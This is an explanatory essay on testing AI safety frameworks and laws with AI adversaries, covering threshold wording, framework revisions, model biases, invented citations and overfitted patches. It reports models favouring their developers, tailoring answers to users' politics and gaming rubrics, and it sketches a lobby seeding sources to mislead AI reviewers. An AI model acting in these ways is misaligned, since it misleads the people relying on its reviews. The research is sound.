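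Under the current text, a company crosses the threshold if it meets either of two tests. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that it observes or expects progress at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI helped much. The second test also requires that the automation of research be a plausible cause of the faster progress and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further.

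Anthropic gives an example in which ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of its models by 9 in a year. Twice that rate would be the progress of two ordinary years in one, or

9 × 9 = 81.

Now suppose that research gets harder. Without AI tools, progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, but the tools keep it at 9. Since 9 is two successive factors of 3, AI has doubled the rate that research would otherwise have had. But progress is no faster than before, so the company has not crossed the threshold by this test. An AI adversary might report this as a loophole. Anthropic considered this kind of case in July and decided that it shouldn't count, because steady progress is not evidence of the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch.

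A mismatch in the definitions looks more like a mistake. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November securities filing in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers a company's expected progress as well as what its models can do.

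However, the policy attaches some duties to individual models. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report omits important information and covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Under a literal reading, the company could cross the threshold because of what it expects, while none of its models counted as highly capable, and the review would not be compulsory. A few extra words in the policy would remove this ambiguity. Even with the current wording, Anthropic could choose the stricter reading, and the Trust can request a review.

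### Why companies want flexibility

Google DeepMind's threshold used to refer to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu found that a later version replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". The new wording has no number or baseline period, which gives an AI adversary fewer details to attack but also makes it harder to show that DeepMind has crossed the threshold.

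A better way to compare frameworks than counting loopholes is to check whether careful readers who apply the text to the same situation agree on what the company has to do. A loophole count would favor vague frameworks, because a clever reader can find gaps in precise promises, while a company that promises only to take "appropriate" measures has hardly anything to evade.

Companies have good reasons not to make their safety frameworks too precise. Anthropic found that fixed tests can miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that specific testing methods can go out of date. It dropped its detailed lists of future safeguards because it found them "overly rigid". OpenAI also expects to keep updating its framework as it learns more. A precise rule based on a bad test could force a company to spend its safety budget on the wrong problem.

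Discretion can also make a company more careful than its framework requires. Since version 3.1, Anthropic's framework has stated explicitly that the company may pause development even when no commitment obliges it to. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. But outsiders can't rely on a company to use its discretion this way.

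### Weakening a framework by revising it

A company that can revise its framework may never need to exploit a loophole in it. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted them.

Zhu measured how often companies weaken their commitments and how openly they do it. The study compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and traced each commitment from the older version to the newer one. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document.

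Readers of the companies' own summaries would have missed much of this. Companies published a changelog or an announcement with eight of the revisions. For 64% of the significant changes in those revisions, including additions, they did not identify what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a mention of the general subject is enough. By the stricter standard, companies failed to report 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu doesn't infer that companies hid the changes on purpose, since the people who write the summaries may be more eager to describe what is new.

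These figures depend partly on language models. Claude helped code the changes, and Zhu checked the disputed cases, but no second person coded the changes independently. The models' codes agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker and less well on whether a company had announced the change.

Comparing versions, like checking citations, is a good task for a model because people can quickly verify what it reports. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing marked-up copies of most revisions, but not of the largest one, version 3.0. Zhu wants regulators to require a list of every significant change and its direction. A marked-up copy would meet that requirement, but someone would still have to work out which edits matter.

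### Testing a model specification

The closest published experiment on a lab's own rules concerns model specifications rather than safety frameworks. A model specification describes how an AI model should behave, and developers use it in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for situations where a specification's principles conflict. Several of the researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, but they checked the models' answers against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one then public.

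Zhang and colleagues started with a list of 3,307 values, such as "business optimization", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models wrote user requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs, with no caveats. They also created versions in which the user leaned toward one value, and ended up with over 410,000 scenarios.

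Twelve models then answered, and a judge model rated how strongly each answer favored each value, from 0 to 6. For each value, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how far they spread around the average. The larger of the two figures was the disagreement score:

*D* = max(SD₁, SD₂).

The cutoff for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which is what would result if six models scored 6 on a value and the other six scored 3. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of 300,000 varied scenarios.

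Models trained on a clear rule should behave alike, so disagreement may indicate a flaw in the text. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had three judge models check whether five OpenAI models had followed the specification. All five broke it in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, but in only 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

Some of these failures did expose conflicts in the text. For example, under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions but also withhold dangerous information. A model asked for information that could serve either research or an attack may break one of these principles whether it answers or refuses. Still, a failure by all five models is weaker evidence of a flaw in the text than an identifiable contradiction, because OpenAI may have written a clear rule and trained its models badly.

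Looking for disagreement between models can also miss a problem that affects all of them. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a conflict between the specification's principles on factual accuracy and on presenting any point of view, but the models' answers were too similar to reveal it.

The judges often disagreed too. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted a model's answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues examined such disagreements and concluded that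 most came from different interpretations of the text, not carelessness. The judges are therefore useful for finding unclear passages but poor at deciding what those passages mean.

A safety framework is harder to test in this way than a model specification. Researchers can collect thousands of a model's answers in a day, but a framework governs only a few executive decisions a year, and researchers can't rerun those decisions to see how often a company would delay a release. The flaws differ too, because Zhang and colleagues looked for principles that conflict, not for ways someone could gain by following the literal wording.

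Testers could still borrow the method. They could describe 100 situations, give several models the draft framework and ask each whether the company would have to delay. The situations might include a model that is good at hacking but not autonomous, or a market with one careless competitor. People would then read the cases on which the models disagree. They should also read a sample of the rest, since the models can all make the same mistake.

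### European standards and the code of practice

Technical standards and codes of practice face the same choice between precision and flexibility. The committees that write standards for the EU's AI Act need wording that suits many companies and products. They can agree more easily that testing should be "appropriate" than on a particular test. An assessor may then have little to check except whether the company has documented its choice of test. The SocioHack simulations included this kind of loophole.

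The EU code of practice requires signatories to include a changelog with each update to their frameworks, explaining how and why they changed. Zhu argues that a company could meet this duty with a general remark, such as that the safeguards have become less prescriptive, without revealing which promises it has dropped.

Templates may make it easier to comply only on paper. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers sample language and blank sections based mainly on the code. It could help a small company write a serious framework, but another company could copy the text and change little about how it operates. Audits don't always catch the difference; the yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy, for example, checks "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An AI adversary could look for this weakness by describing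 a company that has every required document but an unsafe model, and asking which clause the company breaks.

There are no widely known results from using an AI adversary to test a safety framework or an AI standard before its adoption, though companies may have run such tests privately. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's risk assessment, but not of its framework. Zhu and Zhang and colleagues studied texts that companies had already published.

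A first trial would be easy to run, because a company can change its own draft without waiting for a legislature or a committee. Anthropic took five weeks to fix a double meaning that readers found in version 3.0 of its policy. If it had asked several models to apply the draft threshold to a few invented companies, they might have found the problem before the policy took effect.

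## Which biases of the models distort what they report?

Repeating a search can catch flaws that a model missed through random error, but it doesn't correct a bias, which pushes the answers in the same direction every time. A biased model might keep excusing the company that built it, or keep objecting to any rule that changes the status quo. Researchers have measured such biases on political questions, medical answers and news stories, but apparently not on reviews of draft AI rules, so their effects there are partly guesswork.

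### Political lean and the wording of the request

Language models tend to lean left on political questionnaires, but their answers don't reliably predict how they judge an actual law. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire for Swiss parliamentary candidates, and all of them landed in a narrow cluster left of the parliament's average. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the government's summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote. Google's Gemini almost always refused. Most of the others agreed more often with the center and center-right parties than with the left.

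xAI's Grok 4.20 rejected 94% of the proposals and Mistral Large rejected 83%, with little difference between progressive and conservative ones. Such models might reject almost any new duty in an AI law, and a tester could mistake their objections for evidence of overreach. The tester could check for this by presenting the same text once as a proposal and once as an existing law that somebody wants to repeal, then seeing whether the list of flaws changes. Barmettler required one-word answers, so the models might be less negative if they had to explain each flaw.

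A model's answers can also change with the language of the question. GPT-5.4 voted consistently across Switzerland's four national languages 98% of the time, but Mistral Large did so only 50% of the time. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared ten pairs of models by political position and found that the order reversed in four or five pairs when the questions were in Spanish or French instead of English. An EU rule has 24 official language versions, so testers should try more than the English one.

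Some models also adapt their answers to the user's politics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly chosen political identity before asking a question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT sided with users of every political identity, while Claude took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else. Grok 3 accommodated liberal users on abortion, but the later Grok 4.3 didn't. A legislative aide who uses a personal account may therefore get a different review from a colleague in another party. Testers can avoid this by using a new account, and they should record the model version.

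The wording of the request affects how much of a model's own opinion gets into the answer. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, made six models choose a side on 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy. In new conversations, they asked each model to argue for one side or the other, or to help a user who already leaned one way. Two judge models scored the answers from −4 to +4, where a positive score favored the side that the tested model had chosen. If *a* is the score when the request favors the model's own side, and *b* is the score when it favors the other side, then

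influence of the model's opinion = (*a* + *b*) / 2

influence of the request = (*a* − *b*) / 2.

A model that argues fully for whichever side it is asked to support scores +4 for one side and −4 for the other, so its own opinion has an influence of 0 and the request has an influence of 4. When asked to argue a side, the six models came close to this, with averages near 0 and 3.87. When asked to help a user think through a policy question, GPT-5.6 Terra and two others mostly followed the user's view, Grok 4.6 pushed its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer reached no verdict about 88% of the time. Across all subjects, the models did not disclose their own view in 85% of the replies that criticized the user's position.

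This is good evidence for using opposed instructions. A tester can ask one copy of the model to argue that a clause is too weak and another to argue that it is too broad, instead of asking whether the clause is a problem. The model will argue both sides even if one case is poor, so somebody still has to compare them. Pradhan and colleagues also used only one English template for each kind of request. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that models' readings of legal terms are unstable even when only the question's wording changes, so testers should try several versions of each instruction.

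### Favor for text from the same model

A model that judges a patch it wrote may approve it because it has the same blind spots in both roles. It may also prefer its own style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites research suggesting that judge models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

The evidence on self-preference is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge model ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found no detectable preference for a judge's own text over other models' text. It also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favored their own work, nine marked it down and three did neither. Answer quality explains part of the disagreement, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are right.

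Labels have a clearer effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges gave their own work an average score of 5.16 when it was labeled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labeled as another model's. They gave other models' work 5.09 when it was falsely labeled as their own and 4.52 when it was labeled correctly. The label therefore affected the score about seven times as much as who had produced the work.

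Telling a model to be fair may not remove this bias. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to pick the best of four answers, all written by the same model but falsely labeled as coming from different ones. The agents favored answers labeled with more capable models, and often those labeled with a model from their own developer. Telling the agents to load only the columns "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment" removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. A tester should therefore delete the names of authors and models from the files before giving them to the judge model.

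Blind review doesn't solve the whole problem, because a judge can still favor a familiar style. In the medical study, revealing who wrote each text reduced the bias by only about 8%. It is also sensible to add a judge from a different company, since judges can favor related models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a study in which judges scored models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher, even though they never scored their own text.

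### Favor for the developer and for AI

A company can conveniently use its own model to review a rule that would bind the company, but the model may be lenient. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Their measure of partiality adjusts for how positive each model is in general and how bad each story is. It is 1 if a model is entirely favorable to its own company and entirely unfavorable to the others, and 0 if it treats them all alike.

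| Developer | Partiality toward its own company |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No significant effect |

One prompt asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. When the story was about OpenAI accusing DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, a DeepSeek model said no and pointed out that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own use of data. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favorable to DeepSeek. For all four companies with a significant effect, the newest model was the least partial. That may be real progress, but the newer models may also have been better at recognizing a test.

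Betley and colleagues found a subtler form of the bias. In one test, a user with an interesting job was offered a better-paid but duller one, and asked for research on how much an interesting job matters. Some answers cited a paper on how employees can make their work more meaningful. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this task, and Google's were slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues caution that they developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results don't fairly rank the companies.

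Bias can also affect what a model includes in its review of a draft rule. Even if everything it reported was accurate, a biased model could describe a costly duty as overreach and leave out a loophole that would help its developer. Someone checking Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment, mentioned earlier, would therefore have to look for missing criticisms as well as wrong ones.

Testers can measure the bias with the method of these experiments. They could change the company's name throughout a safety framework and compare the flaws that the model reports in each version. This works only if the model can't identify the company from other details, such as a mention of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Finke and Casper recommend using models from more than one company, or no model at all, for politically sensitive research.

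That advice is less useful for a law that restricts the whole industry, because every major developer has a stake in it. Models may also favor AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that changing only the title in a job description to an AI-related one raised the salary that models predicted by about 10%. If models also overestimate the value of AI when they assess regulation, they may exaggerate the downsides of regulating it. Reviewers from outside the industry would be a better check on this bias than another company's model.

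### Invented legal sources

A model's report of a loophole may rest on a court decision or statute that doesn't exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, quotes a news report that translators at the European Parliament have also found references to non-existent laws in texts its members drafted.

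Error rates for legal research tools go out of date quickly. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) cites a test in which products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false information in 17% to 33% of responses, but that test covered an earlier generation of tools. The measured rate also depends on the reference database, because a checker may count a real source as invented if the database lacks it. Newer tools probably make fewer errors, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still filing documents with invented material in April 2026.

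A second model can look for false citations, but it raises many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and let models search for the sources. GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Together, the two figures imply a precision of about 41%, so roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. All five models struggled with subtle errors. GPT-5 needed about 15 steps per excerpt. The models couldn't check some sources because they were behind paywalls in commercial databases.

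A simpler remedy is to use a fixed set of sources. The tester gives the model the draft, the laws it refers to and any relevant decisions, and requires the model to quote the passage behind each flaw it reports. Ordinary software can then check that the passage exists, and a lawyer can decide whether it supports the claim. This should catch invented sources, but the model may still invent facts. In the tax study described earlier, the models were given the law and still assumed facts that would make broken schemes work.

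The set should also include documents that explain why the drafters want the rule. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the changes proposed in 15 Romanian bills and asked them to reconstruct the official reasons. The models did well on routine bills, such as those that put EU directives into national law, but made up plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. Lucau and Voicu conclude that this ignorance of context endangers legislators more than a steady political bias would, though 15 bills is a small sample.

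### When several models miss the same flaw

Using models from several companies partly corrects most of these biases, but the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A tester who picks the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than expected.

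Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to share fewer than one such failure. The number of effective votes is

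*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*),

where *n* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Five of the models would already provide almost two effective votes, so the last four added very little. Cleverer ways of combining the votes barely helped. When the nine models agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time, though independent judges would almost never have been wrong.

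Using models from different companies seems to reduce shared errors somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt style did not eliminate their shared errors. Neither paper tested models on finding flaws in laws, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

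Shared errors also make the capture-recapture estimate described earlier too low, and Kohli's figures give an idea of how far. Suppose a draft has 40 flaws and each of two models finds 20. Independent searches would have about 10 flaws in common, which gives the correct estimate of 40. If *p* is the share that each model finds, the share that both find is

*p*² + *φp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.5 and Kohli's correlation of 0.391, the two models find about 14 of the same flaws. The estimate of the total falls to 20 × 20 / 14, or about 29. The models have found 26 different flaws between them, so the drafter would expect only three more, but 14 remain.

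People add more independent information than models do. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on three tasks, and the models 2.2 to 2.5. At least one lawyer should therefore search the draft without AI before reading the models' reports. Warning the lawyer about bias is not a substitute for this search. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which warnings that a model was sycophantic changed what people thought of it but didn't reliably reduce its influence on them.

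### Material planted for AI readers

An outsider can also bias a review by publishing material for the model to find. In one version, which Charlotin calls "jurisquatting", someone finds a legal question on which little is publicly available and publishes an answer before anyone else does, so that AI tools will retrieve it.

Charlotin's example is a French dispute over whether the Council of State or the Constitutional Council could review a budget adopted by government ordinance. Much of the scholarly debate was behind paywalls, but the constitutional scholar Denys de Béchillon had argued for the Council of State in a clear, free blog post. The AI tools Charlotin asked often gave the same answer and relied mainly on that post. Some noted that the question was open, especially when Charlotin asked in French. Most also cited a post with the opposite conclusion but made little use of it, so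 a balanced list of sources doesn't guarantee a balanced answer.

Nothing suggests that de Béchillon was trying to influence AI tools, but a lobby could do the same thing deliberately. Suppose the EU's AI Office plans a consultation on when a company "substantially modifies" a high-risk AI system and so takes on the heavier duties of a provider. Here is how the lobby might prepare:

1. Months earlier, it publishes several free, well-written articles arguing that changing a system's written instructions never counts as a modification.
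2. Academics who disagree publish in journals that AI tools can't read.
3. An official asks an AI adversary with internet access to look for loopholes in the draft guidelines. It finds the lobby's articles, treats their reading as settled law and doesn't report that companies could use instructions to avoid the duties.

The lobby could also try to create false reports of overreach by publishing stories about harmless startups that the guidelines would supposedly ruin. Propagandists have already used similar methods outside law. Lawfare describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which several of ten leading models repeated false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president and cited Russian propaganda sites.

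The line between planting material and contributing to a debate is hard to draw. Charlotin suggests considering whether the author has an interest in the outcome, whether the article appeared before the debate had really begun, and whether the author has official status, which models may give extra weight. Disclosing an interest may not help much, because disclosures are written for people and models may ignore them.

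A fixed set of sources keeps out planted articles, and it can include the paywalled journals. Betley and colleagues' experiment supports the general idea, since the agents stopped favoring certain labels once they loaded only the questions and answers, but it didn't involve planted legal arguments. A fixed set also keeps out useful knowledge. In the debate over Anthropic's draft bill, one of the best objections came from a workplace safety law that a tester might not have thought to include. An agency could run the search both with and without internet access and have a person examine any flaw that appears in only one version. It could also publish its list of sources with the consultation so others can point out what is missing.

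## Can a rule become overfitted to the AI that tested it?

Drafters who filter out biased and false reports can still misjudge whether their repairs worked. Suppose they patch a draft each time an AI adversary finds a flaw, and stop when it finds no more. The draft may now be sound, or they may have removed only the wording that this adversary tends to attack. In the second case, a lawyer or a newer model could still get around the rule.

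A machine learning model overfits when it trains for so long on the same examples that it begins to memorize their quirks. Its score on those examples keeps rising while its performance on new ones stalls or falls. Similarly, a rule is overfitted if patching has made it look much stronger when tested by the adversary that guided the patches than when tested by anyone else.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Liu and colleagues think it applies wherever people write rules down. The number of flaws an adversary finds in an unpatched draft is a reasonable measure of the draft's quality. Once drafters revise to lower that number, it also reflects how well they have learned the adversary's habits.

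An overfitted rule is worse than an incomplete one. Closing a gap for everybody improves the rule, even if the adversary missed ten other gaps. But if a patch blocks a scheme only when it is described one way, people can describe it differently and still use it, so the patch just makes the rule longer and creates false confidence.

### What happened over 100 rounds of patching

Liu and colleagues ran their patching loop for ten rounds in most experiments, but extended it to 100 for five sets of old rules. The model kept training throughout, and other models wrote the patches.

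| Simulated rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the highest score | Share of real patches matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

Across the five simulations, the model found 219 loopholes and the loop added 198 patches. New loopholes kept accumulating until the end, but the highest scores all came in the first half, so a drafter who watched only the scores would have thought the rules were getting safer. Many later strategies scored poorly yet used the same mechanism as earlier ones, described in more compliant-sounding language. Liu and colleagues saw this particularly in the drug patent and credit card simulations.

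They blame the patches, many of which blocked whatever had earned the points without fixing the underlying cause. Several of the drug patent patches were caps, such as a limit on the number of lawsuits per drug. A company that profits from delaying its competitors still has the same incentive under a cap, and can look for a kind of delay the cap doesn't cover.

The basketball simulation shows why an adversary's failure is weak evidence that a rule is sound. In 100 rounds, the model found only 30% of the loopholes that the real patches closed. Yet the pass rate, apparently the share of strategies that complied with the patches, was zero in the last round, and a drafter might have concluded from this that the rules had no loopholes left.

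The loophole counts may be too high, because a reworded strategy can count as a new one. But such repeats would also support the finding that patches failed to stop the original mechanism. Human drafters might write better patches than the models did.

Liu and colleagues used two further tests to measure how hard the loopholes were to close. In the first, Gemini reduced each strategy to the flaw behind it and counted the fewest separate patches needed to fix it. Loopholes from the trained model and from evolutionary search needed similar numbers on average. In the second, the researchers pooled the strategies from all the methods. In each of five rounds, they patched the most common surviving loophole, and Gemini decided which strategies still worked. The trained model's strategies survived much longer. Many of the evolved strategies had seemed independent but failed quickly as the shared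 patches accumulated.

The number of patches a loophole seems to need is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last. Both tests depend on Gemini's judgment. The strategies in the second test also couldn't adapt to the patches as a company would, so real loopholes may last longer.

### When patches carry over to other judges

A small experiment on rules for AI agents suggests that patching a rule can make it look tougher without improving it much. In *Penumbra*, Rhodes (2026) wrote duties for an AI financial adviser, such as not selectively omitting material information. Judge models used a detailed checklist for each duty. Over five rounds, one model wrote answers that broke 11 of the duties, and the checklists were patched whenever a judge missed a violation.

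The patches caught an extra 3.4% of violations, but the share of compliant answers that the judges wrongly flagged rose from 2.6% to 18.2%. With equal numbers of compliant and violating answers, that is between four and five new false alarms for each extra violation caught. When Rhodes applied the original checklists to every round, the share of violations caught rose from 86.7% to 93.1%, so the adversary's later answers were easier to catch. Rhodes used no human judges, so other models decided which flags were false alarms.

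Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tested more directly whether a text can become tuned to one judge. The texts were prompts that told a model how to answer questions from Swiss law exams. A judge model scored the answers and explained its scores. An optimizer model then used the comments on weak answers to rewrite the prompt, and this was repeated for six rounds. The researchers ran the process with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and again with a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. Then they had each judge score the prompts tuned to the other, using 2,541 new questions.

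These are the average gains over the original prompt for four models, in percentage points:

| Prompt tuned to | Gain according to the lenient judge | Gain according to the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Strict judge | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Prompts tuned to the strict judge gained less when the lenient judge scored them. For three of the four models, even the strict judge gave higher scores to the prompts tuned to the lenient judge. Elganayni and colleagues think this happened because the strict judge's comments led to narrow instructions. One was about how to treat the tax status of general partnerships, which is useless for most exam questions. The lenient judge's comments led to general advice on structuring an answer.

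The strict judge's prompts seem overfitted to the practice questions as well as to the judge. They still improved on the original prompt everywhere, so overfitting reduced the benefit but didn't eliminate it. The experiment used only two judges, which also differ in size and maker, so it can't prove that strictness was the cause.

The result applies to statutes only by analogy, because a prompt instructs a model that is trying to comply, while a law also has to restrain people who want to avoid it. Elganayni and colleagues recommend tuning prompts with a lenient judge, but a lenient adversary would be a poor choice for testing a law because it would overlook loopholes. The more useful lesson for drafters is that specific complaints tend to produce specific text. If an adversary reports that the rule doesn't mention subsidiaries, drafters may add a clause that covers only subsidiaries, and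 the next company can avoid the rule by using a contractor.

Tuning to several judges at once didn't help much either. Elganayni and colleagues tuned one model's prompt to the lowest score given by a panel of three judges. The model gained only 0.8 points with the panel and lost 0.8 with the strict judge alone. They suspect the judges' complaints led to conflicting changes in the prompt.

In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that patching did produce a real improvement. They trained models on medical tasks written by other models. Each task had a rubric listing what a good answer should include and avoid. Before training, an adversary model wrote the most useless answer it could that still met the rubric's criteria. The same model also wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer didn't clearly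 beat the useless one, a repair step proposed new criteria and kept only those that favored the honest answer.

After a rubric's first patch during training, the adversary still found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). Yet the model trained with the adversary scored 0.533 on a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, compared with 0.506 for the same training without the adversary. The patching did not use the physicians' rubrics, so the gain is unlikely to come from overfitting.

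The two loops chose their patches differently, which may explain why Dai and colleagues' loop did better. Rhodes's loop responded to missed violations, while Dai and colleagues also checked each new criterion against an honest answer. They also trained on many rubrics, so a bad patch to one did little harm. A legislature lacks that advantage because a country has only one version of a law.

### Precise rules or broad standards

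Most patches make a law longer and more precise. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) offers a way to judge whether that is worthwhile. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, is set before anyone acts. Courts supply much of the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, when they apply it afterward. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards usually cost more to use because each person has to work out what they require and courts have to decide again in each case.

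Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, and a standard costs *S* and *s*. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of uses, *n*, is large enough:

*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precise rule costs $2 million to write and each company then spends $10,000 on advice. A standard costs $200,000 to write, but each company spends $100,000 on advice. The rule is cheaper overall if more than 20 companies must follow it. By this calculation, a duty that applies to five frontier developers should be a standard, and one that applies to thousands of employers using hiring software should be a rule. Each patch raises both the cost of writing the rule (*R*) and each company's cost of advice (*r*), so a heavily patched rule must cover more companies before it is cheaper than a standard.

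The calculation leaves out avoidance. Some tax scholars argue that precise rules invite it, because an adviser can use them as a guide to repackaging a transaction until it complies, a practice they call creative compliance. The EU's compute threshold, unlike a duty to test "dangerous" models, gives developers an exact amount of training compute to stay below.

In the invented compute rule discussed earlier, an exemption meant to protect a university reopened the scheme the first patch had closed. Patches can also interact with each other. The 58 patches in the drug patent simulation form 1,653 possible pairs, and although most pairs are probably harmless, nobody would check them all by hand.

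Standards have their own weaknesses. Companies can't be sure what a standard requires, and a regulator can adopt a strict interpretation after they have acted. Companies also know their costs better than the regulator does. They can therefore exaggerate the expense of a safety test to argue that skipping it was reasonable, and an AI adversary could help write that argument.

A broad duty can also leave real cases undecided. Rhodes searched for pairs of nearly identical answers on which two judge models reached different verdicts, and found 66 pairs in which the judges disagreed about at least one answer. About 54% of the disagreements disappeared when the judges reconsidered them without the detailed checklists, but 37% disappeared when the judges tried again with the checklists. The checklists' wording therefore explains only about 17 percentage points, and much of the remaining disagreement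 may come from the duties themselves. Drafters can fix a badly worded checklist by rewriting it, but they have to make a new policy choice to settle a case that the duty leaves open.

Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from whether the detail is supplied before or after people act. Drafters could use that distinction by putting the general duty in the statute and precise examples in guidance, and stating that the examples are not exhaustive. A regulator could then update the guidance without changing the law, and a company that avoided every example could still be in breach. But the statute has to be broad enough to support the guidance, or a court may refuse to apply the guidance, as in the Siemens tax case.

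### Testing with an adversary that didn't guide the patches

Machine learning researchers detect overfitting by testing a model on examples held back from training. Drafters can similarly hold back a second AI adversary. It searches the original draft and each later version for loopholes, but the people who write the patches see only the first adversary's reports. A separate team checks both adversaries' reports and applies each version to a list of harmless cases.

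The numbers in this example are invented.

| Version of the draft | Flaws found by the adversary guiding the patches | Flaws found by the held-back adversary | Harmless cases caught (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 18 | 3 |
| After round 1 | 12 | 14 | 3 |
| After round 2 | 7 | 13 | 4 |
| After round 3 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| After round 4 | 2 | 14 | 12 |

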